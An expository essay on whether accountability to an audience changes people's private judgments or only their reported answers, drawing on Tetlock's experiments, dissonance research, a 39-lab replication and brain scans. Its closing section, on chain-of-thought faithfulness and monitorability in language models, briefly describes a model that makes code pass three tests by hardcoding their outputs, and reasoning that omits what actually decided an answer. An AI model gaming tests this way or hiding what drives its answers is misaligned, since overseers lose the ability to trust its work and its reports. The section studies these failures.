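Moderation cannot explain the 1989 results either. Students with no partner averaged 4.80 on a scale with a midpoint of 4, so a general move to the middle would have lowered the average whoever the partner was. But students who expected a liberal and wrote first averaged 5.49.

Before the discussion, Kunka asked the 90 accountable students whether knowing the instructor's views had changed their answers. Only 12 said it had, and only three of these described a change in the direction their group had moved. When students rated how much this knowledge had influenced their answers on a five-point scale, every group averaged below 2. Some students volunteered that they had not altered their opinions, and Kunka had the impression that they would have seen doing so as a betrayal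 of their values.

The students also rated their general political position on a form they knew the instructor would not see. Conservatives' and liberals' ratings were again closer together among the accountable students than among the others. Kunka took this as a sign that the students had moderated their views without realising it and were describing themselves honestly. The form works as a rough private re-test, but it has the usual problem that students had just answered a long public questionnaire and may have stayed consistent with it. The differences were also small. For example, conservatives averaged 4.33 on the seven-point scale with no audience and 4.00 when they expected a conservative instructor.

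There could be other reasons why so few students reported a shift. They may have known they had shifted but not wanted to admit it to a researcher, especially with the discussion still to come. Or a few students may have moved far enough to change a group's average, while the rest truthfully said they had not moved. Kunka had no earlier answers to the same questions, so he could only estimate each person's shift from how far they were from the average of similar students who had no audience. Those estimates were not clearly related to what students said about themselves, but poor estimates would produce that result even if students knew exactly what they had done.

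Kunka used a proposal by the psychologist Glen Hass to explain how people might shift their positions without noticing. Hass proposed that an attitude covers a range of acceptable positions. People choose a position within that range to suit the occasion, and tend to notice only when they go outside it and begin to feel dishonest. Suppose the student would be content with any rating of the death penalty between 4 and 5. If she gives a 5 to a friend and a 4 to her conservative partner, she has neither lied nor changed her mind, and she will probably say that her partner didn't influence her answer.

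## Experiments that announce accountability before or after the evidence

If people can move within a range of acceptable opinions without noticing, asking them won't reveal whether an audience changed how they think. In the 1980s Tetlock used a design that doesn't depend on what people know about themselves. Everyone judged the same evidence, and he varied when they learned they would have to justify their judgment.

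The design has three groups. An anonymous group reads the evidence and gives judgments that nobody will trace to them. An early group learns before reading that they will have to justify their judgments. A late group reads under the same conditions as the anonymous group and learns just before answering that they will have to justify their judgments.

By the time they answer, the early and late groups have the same reason to make a good impression. If accountability changes only what people report, it should change both groups' answers equally. If it changes how people take in the evidence, only the early group's answers should change, because the late group didn't yet know they would be accountable when they read it.

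This design works better for judgments about unfamiliar matters, such as a court case, than for opinions people have held for years. But some of the unfamiliar matters have right answers, and wanting to look accurate is not enough to make people accurate.

### First impressions and better predictions

In an experiment published in 1983, Tetlock gave people evidence from a murder trial. People who read such evidence often show a primacy effect, meaning they give too much weight to whatever comes first. They are more likely to think the defendant guilty if they read the prosecution's evidence first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect*, report that accountable people in this experiment remembered more of the evidence and showed no primacy effect. According to Psych Safety, people relied less on their preconceptions only if they knew they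 were accountable before they saw the evidence.

A wish to look fair could explain the verdicts on its own. If people called the case evenly balanced whichever side came first, the effect of order would disappear. But people who were told after the evidence that they were accountable could have done that too. Better memory is harder to explain this way, because a person can't remember a witness's statement just by wanting to seem attentive.

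In 1985 Tetlock used the design to study why readers tend to think a writer believes what an essay argues, even when they know that someone else chose its position. He gave people an essay for or against affirmative action and told them that the writer had either chosen a side freely or been assigned one. Those who learned before reading that they were accountable made more allowance for the lack of choice. Those who learned afterward treated the essay as the writer's own view, much as the anonymous readers did.

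Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people a stranger's answers to 16 items from a personality test and asked them to predict that person's answers to 16 more. People told before seeing the answers that they would be held accountable described the strangers in more complex terms than people told afterwards or not at all. Their predictions were also more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

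The result for confidence would be weak evidence by itself that accountability changed how people thought. Someone who feels 90 per cent sure can say 70 per cent to avoid looking foolish, and because people are often overconfident, this would make her stated confidence more realistic. But the late group had the same reason to understate their confidence and did not improve. Understating confidence also can't help anyone predict a stranger's answers, so the gain in accuracy is good evidence that the early group thought differently about the answers they read.

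The argument still depends on the late group's failure to change, which could have other causes. These people had formed an impression before they learned that they would have to justify themselves, and Tetlock's own model predicts that people in this position defend what they already think. They had also missed the chance to collect material for a justification. A juror who expects questions may note the points on each side so that she can sound balanced later, but if she learns of the questions only after the evidence, she may not remember enough to do so. In that case, early accountability would change how people read, but their verdicts might still be partly for show.

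### Declining to judge

Later experiments on how people judge essay writers give the presentation account more support. Corneille, Leyens and colleagues (1999), in *Judgeability Concerns*, told 80 Belgian students about someone a researcher had instructed to write an essay against either euthanasia or the closing of coal mines. In the first experiment, the students guessed the writer's real attitude without seeing the essay, using a scale from 1 (totally against) to 13 (totally in favour). The instructions allowed them to circle the midpoint, 7, if they felt they couldn't answer.

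Anonymous students averaged 4.55, so they assumed the writer somewhat agreed with the essay. Those who expected to justify their answers to a research director averaged 5.6, which is closer to the midpoint. Accountability can't have made them read the essay more carefully, because they weren't given one. When Corneille and colleagues provided an essay in later experiments, accountability alone no longer eliminated the bias.

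Corneille and colleagues concluded that people choose to express an uncertain judgment only as far as they feel entitled to. An accountable student might form the same hunch about the writer as everyone else and keep it to herself. If so, the early group in Tetlock's 1985 experiment may also have been withholding a hunch, but this does not explain why the late group didn't withhold theirs.

A student who circles the midpoint can also be sincere. Corneille and colleagues expected accountable students to realise that they had almost no basis for a judgement. A student who realises this and declines to guess has changed her mind about how much she knows, even if she still has a hunch.

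### Irrelevant facts

Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability can make judgments worse. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grades of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Some learned only his study hours, while others also learned irrelevant facts, such as that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In pretests, at least 80 per cent of students had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades.

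Earlier research had found that irrelevant facts make people's predictions less extreme, which psychologists call the dilution effect. To see whether accountability affected all predictions or only diluted ones, Tetlock and Boettger gave other students extra relevant facts. These either pointed the same way as Robert's study hours (for example, he studied 31 hours and loved intellectual work) or pointed the opposite way. The undergraduates also used similar mixtures of facts to judge how likely it was that David, a psychotherapy patient, was a child abuser.

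Before the accountable students read anything, researchers told them they would be interviewed on tape about the information people use to form impressions. They promised the other students that nobody could trace their answers. No group learned that it was accountable only after reading the evidence, so Tetlock and Boettger tested the presentation account another way. They reasoned that if accountability just makes people cautious about what they say, accountable students should stay closer to the middle of the scale whatever they have read.

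The table shows how far the average prediction was from the middle, which was a grade average of 3.0 for Robert and a rating of 6 on an 11-point scale for David.

| Facts provided | Robert, anonymous | Robert, accountable | David, anonymous | David, accountable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| With irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| With facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
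| With facts pointing the opposite way | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

With only the basic facts, accountable students made predictions as extreme as those of anonymous students. When the extra facts all pointed the same way, accountable students' predictions were more extreme, so accountability did not make them generally cautious. But irrelevant facts moved their predictions much further towards the middle than those of anonymous students. For Robert, these facts reduced the distance from the middle by 45 per cent among anonymous students and by 82 per cent among accountable ones. The figures for David were 38 and 82 per cent.

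The students had five minutes to write down their thoughts before predicting, and their notes suggest how this happened. Accountable students tried hard to find meaning in the irrelevant facts. One thought Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability that would hurt his grades. Another thought his cheerfulness showed he was superficial, and a third thought that playing sports meant he had plenty of energy for studying.

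It is hard to see why someone would do this for show. A student who privately thought 31 hours of study settled the matter could have said so and easily defended it in the interview. It would make sense for her to give a worse answer than the one she believed only if she expected the interviewer to prefer it.

She may have expected that. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that people in conversation assume that what others tell them is relevant. A student could infer that the researchers had mentioned tennis for a reason and would want to hear how she had used it. Tetlock and Boettger raise this possibility themselves. But they had told everyone that the information might not be useful, and a student who sincerely assumed it was relevant would have changed her thinking as well as her answer.

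Accountable people could also be presenting themselves by giving whatever answer looks easiest to defend, which isn't always the cautious one. An extreme prediction is easy to defend when several facts all point the same way, but a moderate one looks safer when the facts are a jumble. This explanation fits most of the table. It also fits the notes, because the accountable students may have been preparing for the interview as they wrote. Tetlock and Boettger's test rules out general caution but not this more skilful kind of presentation.

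The complexity scores suggest, though not decisively, that accountability changed how students thought. Among students who read irrelevant facts about Robert, accountability raised the average complexity of their notes from 1.50 to 2.10. When Tetlock and Boettger adjusted for complexity, the correlation between accountability and the extremity of these students' predictions shrank from −0.36 to −0.21. Complex thinking therefore seems to explain part of the effect, though they claimed only moderate support for this explanation. Within the same groups, students with more complex notes made more moderate predictions. But when the extra facts all supported the same conclusion, students with more complex notes tended to make more extreme predictions, so complexity was not simply hedging.

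One result does look like general caution. Accountable students were slightly less confident in their predictions for both Robert (4.39 against 4.71) and David (4.42 against 4.71). They may have felt less sure, or wanted to seem less sure before an interview.

### Forecasts scored against events

People have less room to tailor a forecast to make a good impression, because the outcome will show how good the forecast was. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied a forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. It had 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Forecasters gave probabilities and could update them until each question closed.

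The researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so forecasters could not improve their scores by explaining their forecasts more elegantly. If a forecaster gives an event a 75 per cent chance and it occurs, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2.

Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. Across 135 questions, forecasters who were accountable for their accuracy scored 0.28, while those who were not accountable scored 0.41 (d = 0.49).

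The comparison has serious problems. The unaccountable forecasters had no training and no feedback, and Chang and colleagues say in one passage that they assigned people to this group at random and in another that they did not. Training probably does not explain the gap, because accountable forecasters without it scored 0.27, but feedback might, because accountable forecasters learned their scores about three times a month and could adjust.

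Scoring forecasts against events also doesn't fully rule out that accountability changed only what people reported. Suppose a forecaster says 95 per cent for events that happen 70 per cent of the time. Her Brier score will average about 0.55. If accountability makes her write 70 per cent for fear of embarrassment, while she privately feels as sure as before, her score will improve to 0.42, a change about as large as the gap between the two groups. Such changes in reporting probably don't explain most of the gap, because a group's average forecast is usually less extreme than its members' forecasts, so there was less exaggeration to correct.

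In a better-designed part of the tournament, Chang and colleagues randomly assigned 1,850 trained forecasters to different kinds of accountability. Some had to answer only for their accuracy. Others had to answer for their process, which the researchers scored on activities such as updating forecasts and on how useful other forecasters found their written explanations. Another group had to answer for both.

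The process group's forecasts had an average score of 0.33, where lower is more accurate, against 0.28 for the accuracy group and 0.30 for the group that answered for both. But the process group's explanations were more persuasive. Readers revised their own forecasts after 10.6 per cent of readings, compared with 8.2 per cent for the accuracy group's explanations. When readers revised, their forecasts improved by about the same amount whichever group's explanation they had read. Having to answer for their explanations seems to have made people better at explaining, but not to have made their forecasts as accurate as those of people who answered for accuracy. Chang and colleagues note that people accountable to an audience with other preferences, such as for humour, would presumably write to suit those instead.

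### Experiments where justification changed little

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) found that having to justify judgments did not improve them. In the first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were on a scale from 0 to 50, using features such as leg length and spots. They made 250 practice judgments and learned the correct answer after each one. One group knew from the start that they would sometimes have to explain a judgment well enough for someone else to reproduce it, and they did so after 20 randomly chosen judgments.

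On new bugs, this group's typical error was 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 in a group that explained nothing. In a second experiment, with an easier rule and 110 people, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Analysis of the first experiment favoured the conclusion that justification did not affect accuracy, and people did not switch between applying a rule and comparing new bugs with ones they remembered. They reported less confidence immediately after explaining a judgment, but not on the judgments before or after it. Trying to explain may have revealed gaps in what they knew, or they may have wanted to sound modest.

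These results limit how widely the earlier findings apply, but they don't contradict them. Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy and corrected every practice judgment, so accountability had little room to improve people's judgments further. People who read about a murder case had no such feedback.

Some people may also feel accountable before anyone tells them they are. *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest –Sometimes– Says Study of Two Professions* (2000), from the operations research society INFORMS, describes an experiment on how people distort information before making a decision. Holding salespeople accountable reduced their distortion somewhat, but had no effect on auditors, who distorted less to begin with and seemed to act as if they were always accountable. The researchers also thought that people were unaware of distorting information. If so, the salespeople can't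 have improved just by hiding a distortion they knew about.

### What the 1999 review concluded

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can change how people think or merely what they say they think, depending on the circumstances. Self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and cares more about how people reach a judgment than about a particular outcome.

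Tetlock still held this view in 2017, when he said in an interview carried by Government Executive that only specialised forms of accountability encourage self-critical thought. Tetlock and Mellers likewise write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that differences in the audience can affect what intelligence analysts say or how they actually think. In the forecasting tournament, however, the forecasters who were accountable only for accuracy did best, which casts some doubt on the review's preference for audiences that care about process.

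The student with the conservative partner doesn't meet the review's conditions. Most people in this section's experiments didn't know what their audience thought of the defendant, the essay writer or Robert, so they had no position to copy. The student knows her partner is conservative, so she could move her rating towards his view immediately, even if she heard about him only after reading the evidence and remembered none of it. A late announcement might therefore work well when people know the audience's view, although it failed in Tetlock's experiments.

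An experimenter could find out by giving students the same articles about whether executions deter murder, and telling half of them about the conservative partner before they read and the other half afterwards. If both groups shifted equally towards the partner's view, that would suggest the students were adjusting their answers. If those who knew beforehand shifted more, that would suggest they had read the articles with the partner's view in mind. Both groups would need the same time between hearing about the partner and giving their ratings, because in the 1989 experiment people moved towards a known partner mainly when they had time to think first.

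## Lie-detector tests, brain scans and whether the two explanations can be separated

Tetlock's late announcement meant that people could not read with the audience in mind, though they still had every reason to make a good impression. Other psychologists tried to stop people pretending by persuading them that a machine could detect their real opinions. They wanted to settle a dispute about a related shift, in which people move towards a position because they have just argued for it. This would happen to the student if she adjusted her rating to suit her partner, then defended it and came to believe it.

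### People who argue against their own views

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and look for ways to relieve the discomfort. In Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, students did a dull task and then told the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those paid $1 for the lie later rated the task more favourably than those paid $20. According to the theory, $20 is enough to justify a small lie but $1 is not, so students who lied for $1 could ease the conflict by deciding that the task wasn't so bad.

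Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. For *Dissonance Arousal*, Croyle and Cooper (1983) recruited 30 Princeton men who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten of them wrote arguments for the ban after the experimenter reminded them that they could refuse. Another ten wrote similar arguments because the experimenter told them to start, and the last ten freely wrote arguments against the ban. Everyone then rated the ban on a 31-point scale, as they had in a dormitory survey one to three weeks earlier. The men who had freely argued for the ban moved 7.2 points towards it, compared with 2.5 points for those who had followed instructions.

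In 1971 Tedeschi, Schlenker and Bonoma proposed that people in such experiments don't change their minds. *Opinion conformity as an impression management tactic following performance of an unpleasant task* summarises their view that participants try to look rational, consistent and attractive to an experimenter who has just seen them do something that suggests otherwise. A man who volunteers arguments for a ban and then says he opposes it looks foolish or dishonest. If the experimenter told him to write them, he has an excuse and can safely give his real opinion. Both theories therefore predict that people will report more change when they chose to write, and disagree only about whether the change is real.

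Croyle and Cooper knew of this objection. To make each man worry less about what the experimenter thought, they asked him to put his essay and ratings in an envelope addressed to the university committee supposedly considering the ban. But the committee was an audience too. The men who had a choice signed a consent form that went into the same envelope, and a man who had just put his name to a case for the ban might not want the committee to find a rating that contradicted it.

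### A machine said to read attitudes

The bogus pipeline is a fake lie detector that psychologists used to discourage pretence. An experimenter attaches electrodes to a participant and tells her that the machine detects how she really feels from tiny bodily responses. To convince her, he asks questions whose answers he has secretly obtained, and the machine appears to get them right. She then has to predict what it will show about her opinion on the topic he is studying. If she believes in the machine, she has nothing to gain by lying, because she would expect to be caught. In early studies, people attached to it expressed more dislike of Black people and disabled people than others did on ordinary questionnaires, which suggests that it makes people less polite.

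In 1978, Gaes, Kalle and Tedeschi used the machine with people who had argued against their own views. Those who answered a paper questionnaire reported the usual change of attitude, but those who thought the machine could detect their real attitudes did not. If the machine only discouraged lying, this would be strong evidence that the people who answered on paper had not really changed their minds.

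But electrodes also make people nervous, and dissonance theorists thought this could explain the result. In their theory, people change an attitude to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, so someone who blames the feeling on the electrodes has no reason to change her attitude.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Croyle and Cooper had given this idea some support. In 1974 Zanna and Cooper gave people an inactive pill and said it would make them feel tense. These people did not change their attitudes after arguing against them, presumably because they blamed the pill for their unease. In 1978 Cooper, Zanna and Taves gave people a sedative, an amphetamine or an inactive pill and told them all that the pill was inactive. Among those who had freely chosen to write an essay against their own views, the amphetamine increased attitude change and the sedative reduced it. People who had taken the amphetamine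 moved towards their essay's position even if they had been given no choice about writing it.

Croyle and Cooper repeated their experiment with 30 more Princeton men, this time recording the electrical activity of their skin, which increases with arousal. The men who freely argued for the ban showed an average of 8.1 spontaneous skin responses, compared with 5.5 for those told to argue for it and 4.6 for those who freely argued against it. But the men who freely argued for the ban did not change their attitudes, although the same procedure had produced a large change without the electrodes. Croyle and Cooper concluded that these men had blamed the equipment for their tension. The experimenter had all but suggested this explanation by mentioning that everyone felt some unease at first about being recorded.

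This matters for the bogus pipeline because nobody had told these men that the machine could read their opinions. They believed it was measuring the bodily effects of mental tasks. If electrodes can remove the change without any threat of exposure, Gaes and colleagues' result doesn't show that people lied on paper. A sceptic could answer that students know what lie detectors look like and may have felt exposed anyway.

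In 1984 Stults, Messé and Kerr separated the two effects by letting some people get used to the machine before the experiment began. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) note in *When Replication Fails* that these people still changed their attitudes. A familiar machine should be just as good at catching a lie, but it is harder to blame for sudden unease, so this result favours the dissonance theorists. That conclusion assumes people still believed in the machine, because if familiarity had made them doubt it, they would have felt free to pretend again.

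### Statements that nobody would read

Researchers can also test whether people are performing by having them write something nobody will read. In *Evidence That the Production of Aversive Consequences Is Not Necessary to Create Cognitive Dissonance*, Harmon-Jones, Brehm and colleagues (1996) gave people a pleasant or an unpleasant drink and asked them to write a sentence saying they liked it, then throw it away. Some felt free to refuse, while others had little choice. Those who felt free to refuse came to agree more with what they had written, and Wood reports that they also became more aroused.

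It is hard to see whom participants were trying to impress with a sentence that went into a waste-paper basket. But the researchers knew which sentence they had asked for and would read the rating of the drink, so a participant who had agreed to write that she liked it might still have wanted her rating to match. The experiments were also tiny. Sleegers and colleagues list two of them as having 10 and 11 people in each condition. With groups of ten, an experiment has a good chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least about 1.3, which is very large for social psychology.

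*Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* had participants choose between things they liked about equally and then evaluate them again. People usually come to prefer what they chose, and participants with amnesia showed this change as much as the comparison group did. Someone who doesn't remember making a choice can hardly be trying to look consistent with it. People with normal memories who were distracted by another task also changed as much as the comparison group.

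However, this method can show a change where there is none, because first rankings are partly noise. If someone ranks two pictures equally and then picks one, she probably liked it slightly more all along, and her second ranking is likely to reflect that preference whether or not choosing affected her. This would also happen in people with amnesia. The result therefore counts against deliberate consistency as an explanation, but it is weaker evidence that the choice changed anyone's mind.

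### The same experiment in 39 laboratories

For decades, psychologists on both sides of the debate assumed that people report more attitude change when they have freely chosen to argue against their own views. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based the procedure on Croyle and Cooper's first experiment, which had found an implausibly large effect of choice (d = 2.40).

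In most of the laboratories, students learned that their university was considering a large tuition increase and that a committee wanted to collect arguments. One group wrote arguments for the increase after a reminder that they could refuse, and a second group wrote them because the experimenter told them to. A third group, who could also refuse, suggested other policies for a future committee to examine. Students had up to five minutes to write and then rated the increase. Most had also rated it online at least a week earlier, under an anonymous code.

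The table gives each group's averages. Support for the policy and freedom to refuse are on 1-to-9 scales, and feeling conflicted is on a 1-to-5 scale.

| What students did | Felt free to refuse | Support after writing | Change since the earlier survey | Felt conflicted while writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy when told to | 4.44 | 2.66 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
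| Wrote about other policies by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

Students who had a choice felt freer, but they were no more favourable to the policy than students who had none. The difference in their ratings (d = −0.03, interval −0.10 to 0.04) rules out the effects of 0.5 to 0.8 that earlier meta-analyses had found. Arguing for the policy had a small effect (d = 0.26 compared with writing about other policies). Students who wrote about other policies also moved 0.47 points towards the policy, so about half of the change in the other groups would presumably have happened anyway.

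The largest experiment on the subject did not find that students who volunteered their arguments adjusted their ratings more than those with an excuse. Dissonance theorists and Tedeschi's side had spent years arguing over how to explain that difference, and its absence is equally awkward for both. Most dissonance theorists had regarded choice as essential. On Tedeschi's account, students adjust their ratings so as not to look inconsistent, so those who volunteered should adjust them more.

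Supporters of dissonance theory replied that the students without a choice had not felt constrained enough. Their average rating of 4.44 is close to the middle of the scale, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers and colleagues answered that researchers had interpreted nine earlier studies as support for the theory even though ratings in the same condition were higher still. In another reanalysis, students who felt freer to refuse had changed more after arguing for the policy. This is only a correlation, though. Students with strong opinions about fees might both resist changing their minds and feel pushed into writing.

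The critics also suggested that students had blamed their discomfort on the pandemic, since many laboratories required masks. Dissonance theorists had made the same argument about the electrodes. Sleegers and colleagues pointed out that if masks had removed the need for people to change their attitudes, arguing for the policy should have had no effect either, but it did. They also weren't persuaded by the suggestion that a short unrelated task at the start had weakened the effect. People are nearly always doing something beforehand, so an effect that can't survive a short task would hardly ever occur outside a laboratory.

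Their survey of 104 earlier experiments of this type supports their doubts. The typical experiment had 13 or 14 people in each condition, and none had the 86 needed for a reasonable chance of detecting an average-sized effect in social psychology. With groups that small, experiments that happen to find a significant difference will greatly exaggerate it, and journals are less likely to publish those that find none. Most of the evidence on drugs, pills and electrodes comes from experiments of this size, so it deserves the same caution.

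That leaves the small effect of having argued for something. Students who did so felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the others, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who argued for the policy by choice, those who felt worse supported it less, and the researchers found no sign that discomfort had caused the change. The students may have persuaded themselves by thinking of good reasons to raise fees. They may also have wanted the committee or the researchers to see a rating that fitted their arguments. The experimenters couldn't have influenced the comparison because they didn't know who had argued for the policy, but students could still have tried to look consistent.

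The replication casts doubt on the idea that the student with the conservative partner is more likely to believe her shaded rating if she feels she chose it. Strong pressure may still matter, since nobody in these laboratories faced anything like Kelman's powerful speaker. Spending several minutes on arguments for the other side moved people about half a point on a nine-point scale, so circling a single number would probably move her less.

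### What a brain scan adds

Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell used brain scans in 2011 to try to tell private acceptance from public compliance. People rated the attractiveness of faces and, after each rating, learned what their peers had supposedly thought of the same face. They then rated the faces again in a scanner that tracks changes in blood flow, a rough guide to which parts of the brain are active. Their second ratings moved towards those of their peers. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and the orbitofrontal cortex, two regions associated with how much people value things, also varied with what the peers had said. Zaki and colleagues took this as a sign that the peers' opinions had changed how much people valued the faces, and not just the ratings they reported.

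A brain scan adds a measure that people can't easily adjust to please others. Someone who wants to agree with her peers can press a different button, but she has no obvious way to raise the activity in her nucleus accumbens. If people had changed only their answers, the researchers might have expected this activity to stay the same. It changed along with the ratings, which is better evidence of a real change than the ratings alone.

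Activity in these regions is still indirect evidence, because they respond to many kinds of reward, including money and the approval of others. A person who remembers that everyone liked a face may enjoy agreeing with them, or may find popularity itself appealing, without finding the face any prettier. People were also rating the faces during the scan, so the activity could partly reflect the decision to agree. Scanning people while they look at the faces for an unrelated purpose would reduce this problem, although they might still remember what their peers had said.

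A single scan also cannot show whether a change will last. Huang and colleagues used a similar task and found that ratings had returned to normal within a week, so the scanner may have recorded a sincere but temporary opinion. The participants also did not have to justify their ratings to anyone. A scan of the student as she rates the death penalty would be harder to interpret, because activity in these regions does not reliably show whether someone considers a punishment fair.

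### Theories that can explain either result

In *Impression management versus intrapsychic explanations in social psychology* (1985), Tetlock and Manstead questioned whether any such experiment could decide between the two kinds of theory. Intrapsychic theories, unlike impression management theories, explain behavior by what people want for themselves, such as consistency or self-respect. Tetlock and Manstead argued that theorists on each side could stretch their account to cover almost any result.

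Finding that people give the same answer in private as in public doesn't rule out impression management, because the experimenter reads the private forms, and people may imagine an audience or present themselves well out of habit. The drug experiments don't separate the two explanations either, because a sedative might reduce a person's worry about looking foolish as easily as it reduces dissonance.

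Dissonance theory is just as flexible. It can explain unchanged attitudes, because people may have blamed their unease on something else or decided that the issue was trivial. It fits a finding that people who feel more discomfort change more, because discomfort drives change, and it also fits the opposite finding, because change relieves discomfort. The theory can even explain why people move towards an audience's view. *Cognitive dissonance in groups* (Matz and Wood, 2005) found that disagreeing with a group is enough to cause dissonance, which people reduced by persuading the others, changing their own position or joining a group that agreed with them. So the student's shift towards her partner, which Tetlock's model treats as a way of winning approval, could also be a way of relieving private discomfort.

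Tetlock and Manstead proposed that researchers stop looking for one decisive experiment and instead find out when each process operates. Tetlock's own model, from the same year, is an attempt at this. The 1989 experiment partly contradicted the model, because people who answered immediately hardly moved towards a known partner.

Thirty years later, in *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research* (2015), Leary and colleagues argued that researchers have often confused the wish to maintain a certain state of mind with the wish to get a certain reaction from other people. Their examples include cognitive dissonance, biases in judgment and the need for self-esteem. They called for studies that separate the two kinds of motive.

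These positions conflict less than they seem to. Tetlock and Manstead doubted that an experiment could refute a whole family of theories. Leary and colleagues ask only that an experiment change one motive while leaving the other alone. An experimenter who does this can learn what produced a shift in a particular situation, which is what anyone needs to know to say when each process operates.

### Which designs separate the motives

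Most of the designs that psychologists have used change more than one thing at once.

| Design | What the experimenter means to change | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the discussion | Whether anyone will hear the opinion | The reason to keep thinking about the issue, and any threat to self-esteem |
| Asking the same people again in private | Whether the audience sees the answer | People have already answered once |
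| A separate private group that still expects the discussion | Whether the audience sees the answer | Little, if people trust the promise of privacy |
| Varying why people slant a description | The motive for speaking | How strongly people slant it |
| Recording thoughts before or after the rating | The chance to think before answering | The time available to worry about the meeting |
| Announcing accountability before or after the evidence | Whether people read with an audience in mind | The late group has already formed an impression |
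| Attaching people to a fake lie detector | Whether people think they can lie | How nervous they are, and what they can blame for it |

Delay and brain scans are missing from the table because they don't change anyone's motives. They are additional ways of measuring the result and are most useful when combined with one of these designs. This combination worked well in Echterhoff and colleagues' experiments on slanted descriptions, where money and fun increased the slant but not the later shift in memory. The extra slant would be expected to increase that shift, so it can't explain why the shift didn't grow.

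Telling people early or late that they will be held accountable also comes close to what Leary and colleagues want, at least when the answers can be checked, as with predictions about a stranger's personality. It works less well for the student, because she formed her opinion of the death penalty long before she came to the laboratory.

In theory, the best design includes a separate group whose members give their ratings privately but still expect to have the conversation. They have the same arguments to think about and face the same threat to their self-esteem as people whose partner will see their ratings, but they can't use the ratings to please the partner. Neither Tetlock's 1989 experiment nor Braghieri's had such a group, so neither fully separates the motives.

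An experimenter could also vary whether students have time to prepare. Half would spend five minutes writing down their thoughts while the other half did arithmetic, and within each half only some of the ratings would go to the partner. If students shift only when the partner will see the rating, they are probably changing only what they say. If they shift only after thinking about the issue, and just as much when the rating is private, they have probably persuaded themselves. If they shift only when they have had time to think and the partner will see the rating, they may have used the time to work out what to say.

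The experiment would need several hundred people, because differences between differences are hard to detect. It would also only partly answer Tetlock and Manstead's objection, since a student might agree with her partner in private because she imagines him reading her answers. But the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call impression management. The term usually implies an audience, and her partner would never know what she had written. If she still rates the death penalty more favourably, the conversation has changed the opinion she gives when her answer has no consequences, whatever she was imagining.

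## Tests of whether a language model's written reasoning produced its answer

Unlike the student, a language model can go through the same experiment any number of times without remembering earlier runs. A researcher can therefore ask it the same question with and without a hint about what someone wants to hear. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and the researcher can read and even edit it.

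Researchers call a language model's written reasoning a chain of thought. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running all the text so far through its network once, which limits how much it can work out for each token. To give 17 × 24 straight away, it must do the whole multiplication within that limit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, it can use both numbers from the text and only has to add them. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write such steps at length by rewarding them for good results.

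A chain of thought is therefore part of the model's calculation as well as text that a person can read. The lists of thoughts in Tetlock's 1989 experiment mostly recorded thinking that the students had already done. But a model also does a great deal of calculation that never appears as text, so its chain of thought can leave out something that affected the answer or include steps that did not.

### Complete reasoning and useful reasoning

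Faithfulness is the degree to which a model's written reasoning accurately describes what produced its answer. Because the network's workings are hard to interpret, researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour, as Arcuschin and colleagues explain in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, giving a plausible argument each time. Something other than those arguments, perhaps a tendency to answer yes, must have helped produce the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions, although reasoning models were generally more faithful than others.

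Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can detect what the model is doing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include what an observer can learn from the model's actions and outputs.

Reasoning can be incomplete and still useful to a reader. A model told to repair a program until it passes a set of tests might write that the tests only try three inputs, so it will make the program return the expected results for those three. Even if it doesn't write how it noticed this or why it gave up on a real repair, a supervisor who reads the reasoning learns that the program doesn't work. Leaving out the same amount of detail could be much more serious when a model answers a medical question. If it discusses the patient's symptoms but doesn't mention that the patient's own guess decided its answer, the reader lacks the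 information she most needs to judge that answer.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne and colleagues tested whether other models could predict a model's behaviour better when they saw its explanations. For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions from 71.2 to 81.4 per cent, removing about a third of the mistakes. Explanations unrelated to how the model works would not have helped this much, but 18.6 per cent of the predictions were still wrong.

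### Adding a hint

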